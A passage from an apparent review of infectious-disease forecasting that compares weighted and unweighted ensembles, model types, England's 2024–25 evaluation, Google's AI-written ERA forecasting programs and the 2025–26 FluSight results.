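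Dudley and Eisenberg conclude that hubs should reward models for making errors that differ from other models' errors, as well as for making small errors. But they overstate the possible gain in their example. They assume 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each with 0.95 times the baseline's error, and calculate that the ensemble would have 0.03 times the baseline's error. The correct figure is about 0.18, because averaging divides the variance by 28 and therefore the error by the square root of 28.

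Different types of model may also make similar errors. When a new variant or a change in testing shifts the counts unpredictably, a compartmental model and a neural network will miss in the same direction. The European data are consistent with this. Becker and colleagues found no clear advantage for ensembles that mixed two or more model types over those with a single type, or for ensembles whose members' forecasts were further apart. However, few single-type ensembles were available, and the models included neither near-copies nor very poor ones, so the result does not show that a hub could add ten versions of one model without harming its forecasts.

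### Why past scores make poor weights

An ensemble can also give more weight to models that have forecast well. Ray and colleagues calculated each model's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and set its weight in proportion to

e^(−θ × relative WIS)

If θ is 0, all models receive equal weight. If θ is 5, three models with relative WIS of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 receive weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have given the ensemble its best score over the same 12 weeks, and included only the ten best models.

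Giving models unequal weights improved the US forecasts of both cases and deaths up to April 2021, the period used to develop the method. The researchers then fixed the settings and tested the method on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. It was still more accurate than equal weights for deaths, but less accurate for cases. The hub began using weights for its official death forecasts in November 2021.

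A few models, including Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, forecast deaths well throughout, but the best models for cases kept changing. Past scores come from an earlier part of the wave, and around a turning point the method that was right then is often wrong now. The twelve-week series from earlier shows how badly choosing a method by its recent scores can go, using a forecaster who always picks whichever of growth extrapolation and persistence had the lower average error over the previous three weeks.

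| Week | Method with the better recent record | Its error | Error of the other method | Error of the average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Growth extrapolation | 135 | 100 | 18 |
| 7 | Growth extrapolation | 140 | 20 | 80 |
| 8 | Persistence | 130 | 111 | 120 |
| 9 | Persistence | 130 | 29 | 80 |
| Mean | | 134 | 65 | 74 |

The rule picks the worse method four weeks in a row. It chooses growth extrapolation just as growth stops, and persistence just as a steady decline begins. Always using persistence would have given a mean error of 95, and always using growth extrapolation 104. The equal average does better than either only because of week 6, when growth extrapolation was too high and persistence too low. In the other three weeks both methods were too high, and averaging them gained nothing overall. Real ensembles rarely fail in such a clear-cut way, but Ray and colleagues describe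 the same lag in the Delta and Omicron waves.

They also calculated, with hindsight, which weights would have been best each week. One week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's. Weighted ensembles would therefore have to change their weights often, but weights based on a 12-week record change slowly.

Limiting any one model's weight reduces the damage. In a retrospective test on US cases, limiting each model to 20% or 30% greatly improved the weighted ensemble, mostly in short periods near peaks. The hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022.

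In Europe, weighting did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues suggest that missing forecasts were the reason. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, and as a result many countries had forecasts from only a few of the ten models that the method chose as best overall.

Becker and colleagues avoided this by choosing models separately for each country. At each date they picked the best three, five, eight or ten models from the previous four weeks, then combined them with equal weights or with weights based on their scores. On average, these combinations did about as well as the median of all the models. The one clear exception was cases in Poland, and they found nothing about the models chosen there to explain it. They advise hubs to collect about four to six models and take the unweighted median.

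Fox and colleagues had more success with selection, but they mainly compared selected ensembles with random ensembles of the same size. Ensembles of the models with the best individual records beat random ones 63% of the time. Combinations chosen for their past performance as ensembles did so 88% of the time. Individual records are a weaker guide because two good models may make the same errors. Even so, the four-model combination with the best past performance only matched the hub's published ensemble of all models, and adding more models to the combination often made it worse. Selection can therefore help an organisation that can run only four models, but a hub that already has 20 gains little from it.

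### Weighted influenza ensembles over three seasons

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) at the CDC tested weighting again on influenza admissions in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. They built six weighted ensembles for each of three seasons, using Ray and colleagues' formula with the 30% limit. Each version used either a mean or a median, with a look-back period of two, four or six weeks. The table gives each version's WIS relative to the unweighted median ensemble, so values below 1 are improvements.

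| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National** | | | |
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Persistence baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 |
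| **States and territories** | | | |
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

In every season at least one weighted version won, but this is weak evidence for weighting because there were six weighted versions to choose from. Nationally, the winner changed every season. In 2024–25 the mean ensemble with a two-week memory had a WIS 20% lower than the unweighted median's, but in 2022–23 its WIS was more than twice the median's and worse than that of the persistence forecast.

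Frutos and colleagues suggest that short memories suit seasons with several peaks and rapid changes, such as 2024–25, and that longer ones suit steadier seasons. That is plausible, but a forecaster would need to know in November which kind of season was coming. They conclude that the unweighted median may remain preferable until one weighted version consistently does better.

Their state results are a little more encouraging than that conclusion. Both versions with a two-week memory beat the unweighted median in all three seasons, though by only 2% to 4% in the last two. Because many states have the same wave, these results count as only three seasons of evidence.

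### Mechanistic, statistical and machine-learning models

Influenza is the best disease for comparing types of model because FluSight has run for so long. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons and compared statistical models, mechanistic models (those that represent transmission, such as compartmental models), machine-learning models and hybrids. Teams forecast outpatient visits for influenza-like illness in the first six seasons, from 2014–15 to 2019–20, and hospital admissions in the other four, from 2021–22 to 2024–25.

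No type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the outpatient seasons but had no consistent lead in the hospital seasons. This may be because they had many past seasons of outpatient data to learn from, while hospital admissions were a new target. But the teams and the scoring method also changed, and any of these changes could have removed the lead. ContagionLive's *flu forecasting models consistently more accurate than historical baseline models* describes an earlier multi-season comparison that found no substantial difference between mechanistic and statistical models, which would also fit a smaller difference in the earlier seasons.

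Ensembles were the most dependable choice. The official FluSight ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year. However, *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* reports that two individual models, COVID NearTerm and LEMMA, consistently outperformed the COVID-19 ensemble in California's counties, even after accounting for how often each model took part.

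*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on forecast accuracy*, by Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, compared 47 COVID-19 models from the European hub using 181,851 predictions. Differences between model types became minimal once the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each forecast. Without this adjustment, a type can look worse than it is because its models happen to cover harder countries or weeks. Single-country models did slightly better than multi-country models, perhaps because the single-country teams knew the local data and policies.

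### What an archive leaves out

If model types perform alike, the choice of method may hardly matter, or the labels may be too crude to show when it does. For its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the CDC sorted models into statistical, mechanistic and machine-learning types using the descriptions that teams submitted. Many models combine several approaches, and researchers can reasonably disagree about where one belongs, as with USC-SIkJalpha. A label also leaves out the data a team used, how it handled reporting errors and whether someone adjusted the results by hand, so if a mechanistic model does better than others, its equations may not be the reason.

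A model can also change while keeping its name. InfluPaint forecasts influenza by generating whole seasons with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. It ranked ninth of 17 in the 2022–23 FluSight season. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, that early version failed to join its generated weeks smoothly to the observed ones. The team then changed the algorithm and the training data, and by 2024–25 InfluPaint was among the top models. Because of these changes, its average performance over the three seasons would not describe any one version of the model.

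Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to forecast better, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may learn from experience, as InfluPaint's did, but weak teams may also be more likely to leave. Becker and colleagues saw something similar in the European death forecasts, where models with worse recent scores were a little more likely to be missing the following week. Following the same teams over time would help separate learning from dropping out, but it would not show which change to a model improved its forecasts. That requires running the model with and without the change on the same data.

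### England's winter of 2024–25

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) could run such tests because it had built all of its models itself. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, re-ran the agency's six COVID-19 and five influenza models for every week of the season. All were statistical and forecast hospital admissions over the next 14 days. The researchers then built every possible three-model ensemble and estimated each model's contribution by comparing the average score of the ensembles that included it with the average for all the ensembles.

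How much a model contributed to the ensembles depended on the phase of the epidemic. The influenza model based on cubic regression tends to continue exponential growth or decline, and it hurt the ensembles most around the peak. Exponential smoothing and a random walk, which give nearly flat forecasts, helped around the peak. Models based on growth rates tended to contribute more during rises and declines. One experimental COVID-19 model, which extrapolated the growth rate, worsened the ensembles' WIS by up to 50% around December, and the agency has since dropped it.

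This pattern suggests changing the weights with the epidemic phase, and Ray and colleagues consider weights based on recent trends the most promising approach for models with a long record. But forecasters do not know they are at a peak until it has passed. The ensemble that Béchade and colleagues weighted by the reproduction number led on simulated outbreaks but not on real ones.

The agency's live influenza ensemble had a WIS per head of population 58% lower than the average of its individual models. For COVID-19, the live ensemble did about as well as the average model. It was 2% better according to the paper's abstract, but slightly worse according to the scores in its results. COVID-19 admissions were nearly flat that winter, so an ensemble had little room to improve on the individual models.

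Larger ensembles were not always better. The live COVID-19 ensemble, which often had more than three models, scored 43% worse on the weighted interval score (WIS) than the average three-model ensemble built afterwards. Hindsight explains some of that gap, because the re-run models used revised data and settings chosen at the end of the season. When Kennedy and colleagues rebuilt the live ensembles from the re-run versions of the same models, the scores usually improved.

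The best combination also depended on what the forecast was for. The agency forecast the number of admissions and whether they would rise by at least 20% over two weeks, fall by at least 20% or stay stable. The live influenza ensemble had a 47% better WIS than the average three-model ensemble, but a 22% worse score for direction. A hospital manager planning beds might therefore want a different ensemble from an official watching for a turn in the epidemic. The results on which models help at a peak come from one influenza wave, and the agency's forecasts paused over Christmas, when that wave peaked.

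## Real-time hospital forecasts since 2023 and the test of AI-written models

The English forecasts were for hospital admissions, as most organised forecasts of respiratory disease have been since 2023. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped accepting case forecasts in February 2023. Johns Hopkins University, whose counts the hub had used for scoring, stopped collecting data on 10 March, and the hub published its last evaluation of case and death forecasts three days later. By then many people were testing at home, where no laboratory reported the results, so reported cases became a steadily poorer measure of infections.

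Hospital admissions depend less on testing habits than case counts do, and hospitals need admission numbers to plan beds. The hub paused in the summer of 2024 and restarted late that autumn under the CDC, according to *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, NFIDD's teaching material for a forecasting course. CDC's *Behind the Model* says the hub now collects forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions and combines them into one ensemble.

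### What carries over to case counts

Admissions and cases both rise and fall with infections, so a method that mishandles turning points in one will probably mishandle them in the other. Comparisons of methods for forecasting admissions are therefore still useful to someone forecasting cases. The size of the errors carries over less well, because case forecasters have fewer early signals. Most people reach hospital some days after they could have tested positive, so case counts, emergency visits or wastewater can give early warning of a change in admissions, much as cases did for deaths.

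Admissions are also noisier than cases because they are much rarer. From chance alone, a state with 50 admissions a week would typically see swings of about 14% (1/√50), and a state with 5,000 cases would see swings of about 1.4%.

The horizons also differ slightly. In 2023–24, the CDC defined its influenza target as admissions in the current week and up to three weeks afterwards. The nearest forecast therefore covers a week that has already begun, which should make it easier.

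### How ERA writes a forecasting model

ERA, the Google system described earlier, can work on any task that a computer can score. For COVID-19, it forecast weekly hospital admissions in 52 states and territories and was scored by the WIS. As noted earlier, its retrospective lead over the CDC ensemble came mostly from revised data.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives a description of the task and writes a forecasting program. ERA runs the program and scores its forecasts, then gives Gemini the code, the score and the output log and prompts it to improve the program. Each COVID-19 search produced a tree of 2,000 programs, in which every new program branches off the one it modifies.

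To decide which program to modify next, ERA calculates a priority for each:

priority = rank score + (1/n) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

The rank score runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, and n is the number of programs so far. A program's visits are 1 plus the number of its descendants. Total visits are the sum of visits over all programs.

Suppose there are ten programs and 25 total visits. The best program has a rank score of 1 and three descendants, so it has 4 visits and a priority of 1 + 0.5/5 = 1.10. The second-best program has a rank score of 0.89 and no descendants, so it has 1 visit and a priority of 0.89 + 0.5/2 = 1.14. ERA modifies the second-best program next. This keeps the search from working only on one line of programs that has stopped improving.

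For each forecasting period, ERA scored the programs on the six weeks just before it and kept the best one. The programs could learn from data going back to August 2020, and their only other input was each place's population. Missing admissions became zeros, so a state that failed to report looked like one with no admissions.

Choosing the best of 2,000 programs by their scores on six weeks of data selects for luck as well as skill. If the programs' scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5%, the best would look about 17% better than average, and its lead would disappear in the following weeks. ERA's programs share much of their code, so the real effect is probably smaller. Even so, a program's score on the six weeks used to select it is not reliable evidence of how well it forecasts.

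*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* compares the tree search with a simpler procedure that asks the language model for 128 separate programs and keeps the best. On an influenza task, the tree search's WIS was 9% to 22% lower with each of the five language models tested. Because these scores are from the validation weeks, they show that the tree search is better at lowering the score it is given, but not that the resulting models forecast later weeks better.

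### The retrospective result

In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in May 2026, ERA has an average WIS of 26 for the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the official COVID-19 ensemble. Bracher and Funk's criticism still applies, because the test used revised data, as available on 1 May 2025, for the whole season instead of the data forecasters could have seen on each date.

Google's researchers also used ERA to rebuild and combine other people's methods. They gave it the short public descriptions of eight models in the hub, and its versions beat six of the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the originals had used. A language model then compared pairs of the rebuilt models and described how to merge them, and ERA wrote the hybrids. Of 26 hybrids, 11 scored better than both of the models they combined.

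Fourteen of these strategies beat the official ensemble: ten hybrids, one rebuilt model, and three based on ideas from Google's research assistants, Deep Research and AI co-scientist. The test covered three forecast dates, from 5 to 19 April 2025. With four horizons and 52 places, there were 624 forecasts, but they all come from the same two weeks of one season. The 14 strategies also had the same data advantage as in the main result, as did the rebuilt models that beat their originals. The 14 wins are therefore weak evidence that any of these models would have beaten the ensemble in real time.

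Two simple models appeared most often in the winning hybrids. UMass-ar6_pooled is an autoregression on the last six weeks with the same weights for every state. CMU-climate_baseline forecasts from what happened at the same time of year in past years and ignores the current trend. Merging CMU-climate_baseline with a machine learning model gave the hybrid a seasonal average to start from, so the machine learning part only had to predict departures from that average.

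In *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (September 2025), a forecaster at the University of Virginia called the preprint's result intriguing and asked for a test under live conditions. The forecaster warned that "retrospective performance is not the same as live forecasting," because live forecasters have to cope with late corrections and with states that do not report at all.

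### Real-time COVID-19 scores

NFIDD scored the live forecasts that teams submitted to the COVID-19 hub from November 2024 to July 2025, including those from a Google model. The table shows a selection of the 19 entries.

| Model | Forecast dates | Places | Average WIS | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble (median) | 33 | 53 | 41.2 | 91% |
| UMass-ar6_pooled, an autoregression | 32 | 53 | 47.1 | 92% |
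| UMass-gbqr, decision trees | 32 | 53 | 51.0 | 84% |
| CEPH-Rtrend_covid, a renewal model | 33 | 53 | 52.6 | 83% |
| Hub baseline (persistence) | 33 | 53 | 59.7 | 85% |
| CMU-climate_baseline, past seasons | 32 | 53 | 130.4 | 93% |
| Google_SAI-Ensemble | 12 | 53 | 25.7 | 85% |
| CFA_Pyrenew-PyrenewHEW, from the CDC | 11 | 47 | 7.6 | 88% |
| Metaculus-cp | 22 | 1 | 1,315.2 | 100% |

The last three rows show why these averages shouldn't be used to rank models. The CDC model's score of 7.6 covers 11 dates and only two of the four horizons, and probably excludes the national total. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, covered a single place, evidently the whole country, where the counts and therefore the errors are far larger than in any state.

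Google's 25.7 has the same problem, because its 12 dates may have been quiet. It is close to ERA's retrospective 26 only by coincidence, because ERA's figure covers a whole season but no national forecasts. Google's intervals were slightly too narrow, and half of Google's penalty came from forecasts that were too low.

Eight entries, including the ensemble and the baseline, have nearly complete records of at least 31 dates, which makes them easier to compare. The ensemble did best, with a WIS 31% below that of persistence, followed by the autoregression at 21% below. The seasonal model had more than twice the error of persistence, mainly because its forecasts were too high and too wide. It may have projected another winter like earlier, larger ones. A model can thus forecast poorly by itself and still be useful in a hybrid.

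Google Research (2026) reported in April that its forecasts had ranked at or near the top of the public leaderboards for COVID-19 and influenza since it began submitting to each. Those leaderboards score forecasts on the logarithmic scale, which gives small states more weight than the table does. The biostatistician Nicholas Reich, who led the US hub during the pandemic, runs the leaderboards and helps lead Google's forecasting work. Since the forecasts and admission counts are public, anyone can recalculate the rankings.

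### The influenza season of 2025–26

In the live test requested in the response to the preprint, Google's team submitted influenza forecasts for every state each week from the start of the 2025–26 FluSight season in November. The team made each forecast before the outcome and later data revisions were known, and a language model's training data could not have included information about the season.

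CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), published on 30 September 2026, covers forecasts of flu hospital admissions in the 50 states, Washington, DC and the whole country. Thirty-four teams submitted forecasts from 53 models, and 39 of the models met the rules for inclusion, which required forecasts for at least 75% of the targets. On the main measure, relative WIS, Google's model came first and the official ensemble came seventh. Shamsi (2026) announced Google's result in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day the evaluation appeared.

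Only 12 of the 39 models, including the ensemble, consistently beat the persistence baseline (a flat forecast) in every jurisdiction. This is a demanding standard, because a model that is excellent overall fails it by losing in one small state.

Google's first place among the 39 models is good evidence that its model was better than most. If all 39 had been equally good, Google's would have had a 1 in 39 chance of winning. Google had also published its method before the season, so nobody picked the model out afterwards because it had won. The result is weaker evidence that the model was better than those in second or third place, since the season had a single national wave and a slightly different one could have reordered the leaders.

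The result also does not show how much the AI system contributed. Google Research describes the forecasts as a follow-on to the ERA experiments, but one of the most experienced forecasters in the field is among those leading the work. The model's name, listed as Google_SAI-FluEns in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), suggests that it combines several models, which usually improves accuracy whether people or AI wrote them. To separate these effects, the same team would have to forecast the same season with and without ERA. The season does show that a team using AI-written software can beat specialist teams under real-time conditions, which the retrospective study could not show.

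### How long a lead lasts

A model's ranking can change quickly, as happened with InfluPaint, the diffusion model described earlier. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports how it ranked in two seasons among models that submitted forecasts in at least 70% of weeks.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average WIS | 61.9 | 97.9 |
| Rank by average WIS | 24th of 27 | 1st of 36 |
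| Relative WIS | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Rank by relative WIS | 20th of 27 | 11th of 36 |

InfluPaint rose from near the bottom to first place by average WIS in 2024–25, even though its average WIS got worse. Its score worsened because the season was larger and every model's errors grew with it. It ranked 11th by relative WIS. The two rankings would normally agree if every model had forecast the same weeks and places, so the gap probably reflects missing forecasts, which relative WIS adjusts for.

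The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists PSI-PROF as the best model of the 2024–25 season by WIS, at 128.6 against 140.8 for the official ensemble. By mean absolute error the best was CEPH-Rtrend_fluH, at 187.4 against the ensemble's 196.6. Three different models have therefore ranked first for that season, depending on the score and on which forecasts the scorer included.

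The official ensemble has been steadier. The table adds two earlier seasons from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

| Season | Models evaluated | Models that beat the baseline | Rank of the official ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 23 | 6 | 2nd |
| 2022–23 | 18 | 12 | 5th |
| 2025–26 | 39 | 12 (in every jurisdiction) | 7th |

The standard was stricter in 2025–26, so the counts in the third column do not show a trend. The ensemble did not rank first in any of the three seasons, and six models ranked above it in 2025–26. Some of those six may themselves have been ensembles, which the CDC treats as a separate type of model. A health department choosing a model in November has difficulty knowing which ones will rank highest. A department that had relied on the 2023–24 ranking would have dismissed InfluPaint just before its best season.

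Google's model is the strongest candidate for a lasting lead because it did well on two diseases and ERA can rewrite its code as conditions change. A second influenza season would test whether its lead lasts much better than any further analysis of the first.

### The weeks around the New Year

Average scores have improved, but sudden changes are still hard to forecast. Influenza admissions in the United States began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The CDC reports that the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the increase in late December and the decline in mid-January, and that forecasts in general became less accurate around periods of rapid change.

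The US case forecasts showed the same pattern in 2020 and 2021, though they covered a different disease, used a less reliable measure and came when forecasters had several years' less experience. The pattern also recurs at the same time of year. In 2023–24, according to the CDC, interval coverage was lowest on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked.

Winter waves often peak around the year-end holidays, which also disrupt data reporting and people's contacts. A forecaster who sees admissions fall in the last week of December cannot easily tell whether the wave has peaked or hospitals are reporting late. Better handling of late reports would reduce the error somewhat, but it would not show when the wave turns.

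Google's model ranked first on average, but it could have done so without predicting the December rise, either by being more accurate in other weeks or by making smaller errors than its rivals during the rise.

### Germany and the rest of Europe

Germany's recent forecasts are closer to case forecasting than the American ones. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a real-time project that used eight models to forecast visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Visit counts, like case counts, depend on how many sick people seek help. The project also forecast confirmed cases of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), but it used only one model for each, so it provides little evidence about which methods suit case counts.

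All the German figures change after their first publication, so the teams added a nowcasting step, which estimates the final values of the latest, incomplete counts. If 600 visits have been reported for the latest week and about 75% of reports usually arrive by that point, the nowcast is about 800, and the forecast starts from that number.

The nowcasts were convincing overall, but some were too high in early January. The Christmas break disrupts the usual timing of reports, and a model that expects many late reports will add too much when few arrive. This error carries over into the forecast. If the nowcast is 800 and the true figure is 700, the forecast will be 14% too high even with a perfect estimate of growth.

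Most of the models beat simple benchmarks, and their prediction intervals were well calibrated overall. Most of the differences in accuracy between the models and persistence were statistically significant once the comparison included separate forecasts for age groups. Age groups add observations, but if they all rise and fall with the same wave, they add less information than the same number of independent observations would.

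Many models again did poorly around the peak, forecasting curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections, they forecast that the decline would start in late January, but it started in mid-February.

Some flatness is unavoidable when the date of a peak is uncertain. Suppose a wave will follow the counts 400, 700, 1,000, 700 and 400, and its peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. The average forecast for those weeks is 700, 800 and 700, although every possible wave reaches 1,000. A flat central forecast can therefore be reasonable if its intervals are wide enough to contain the real peak. But uncertainty about the date does not explain why so many models made the same error of turning down too early. These models may have learned the usual timing from earlier seasons, or damped growth too strongly.

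The German ensemble was among the best forecasts but, unlike the ensembles in related earlier projects, did not consistently beat the individual models. One possible reason is that many of the models made the same timing error. If six of eight models forecast a downturn three weeks too early, the median of the eight also turns down too early.

The European ensemble for influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections did better. Over two seasons it beat both persistence and the individual models in most countries and rounds, measured by WIS and by absolute error. Its intervals were fairly reliable but tended to be too narrow, particularly in some countries. Its lead shrank in certain weeks, probably because fewer teams took part, the data were noisier or the epidemic was changing. Losing teams over the holidays matters because that is when their forecasts are most needed.
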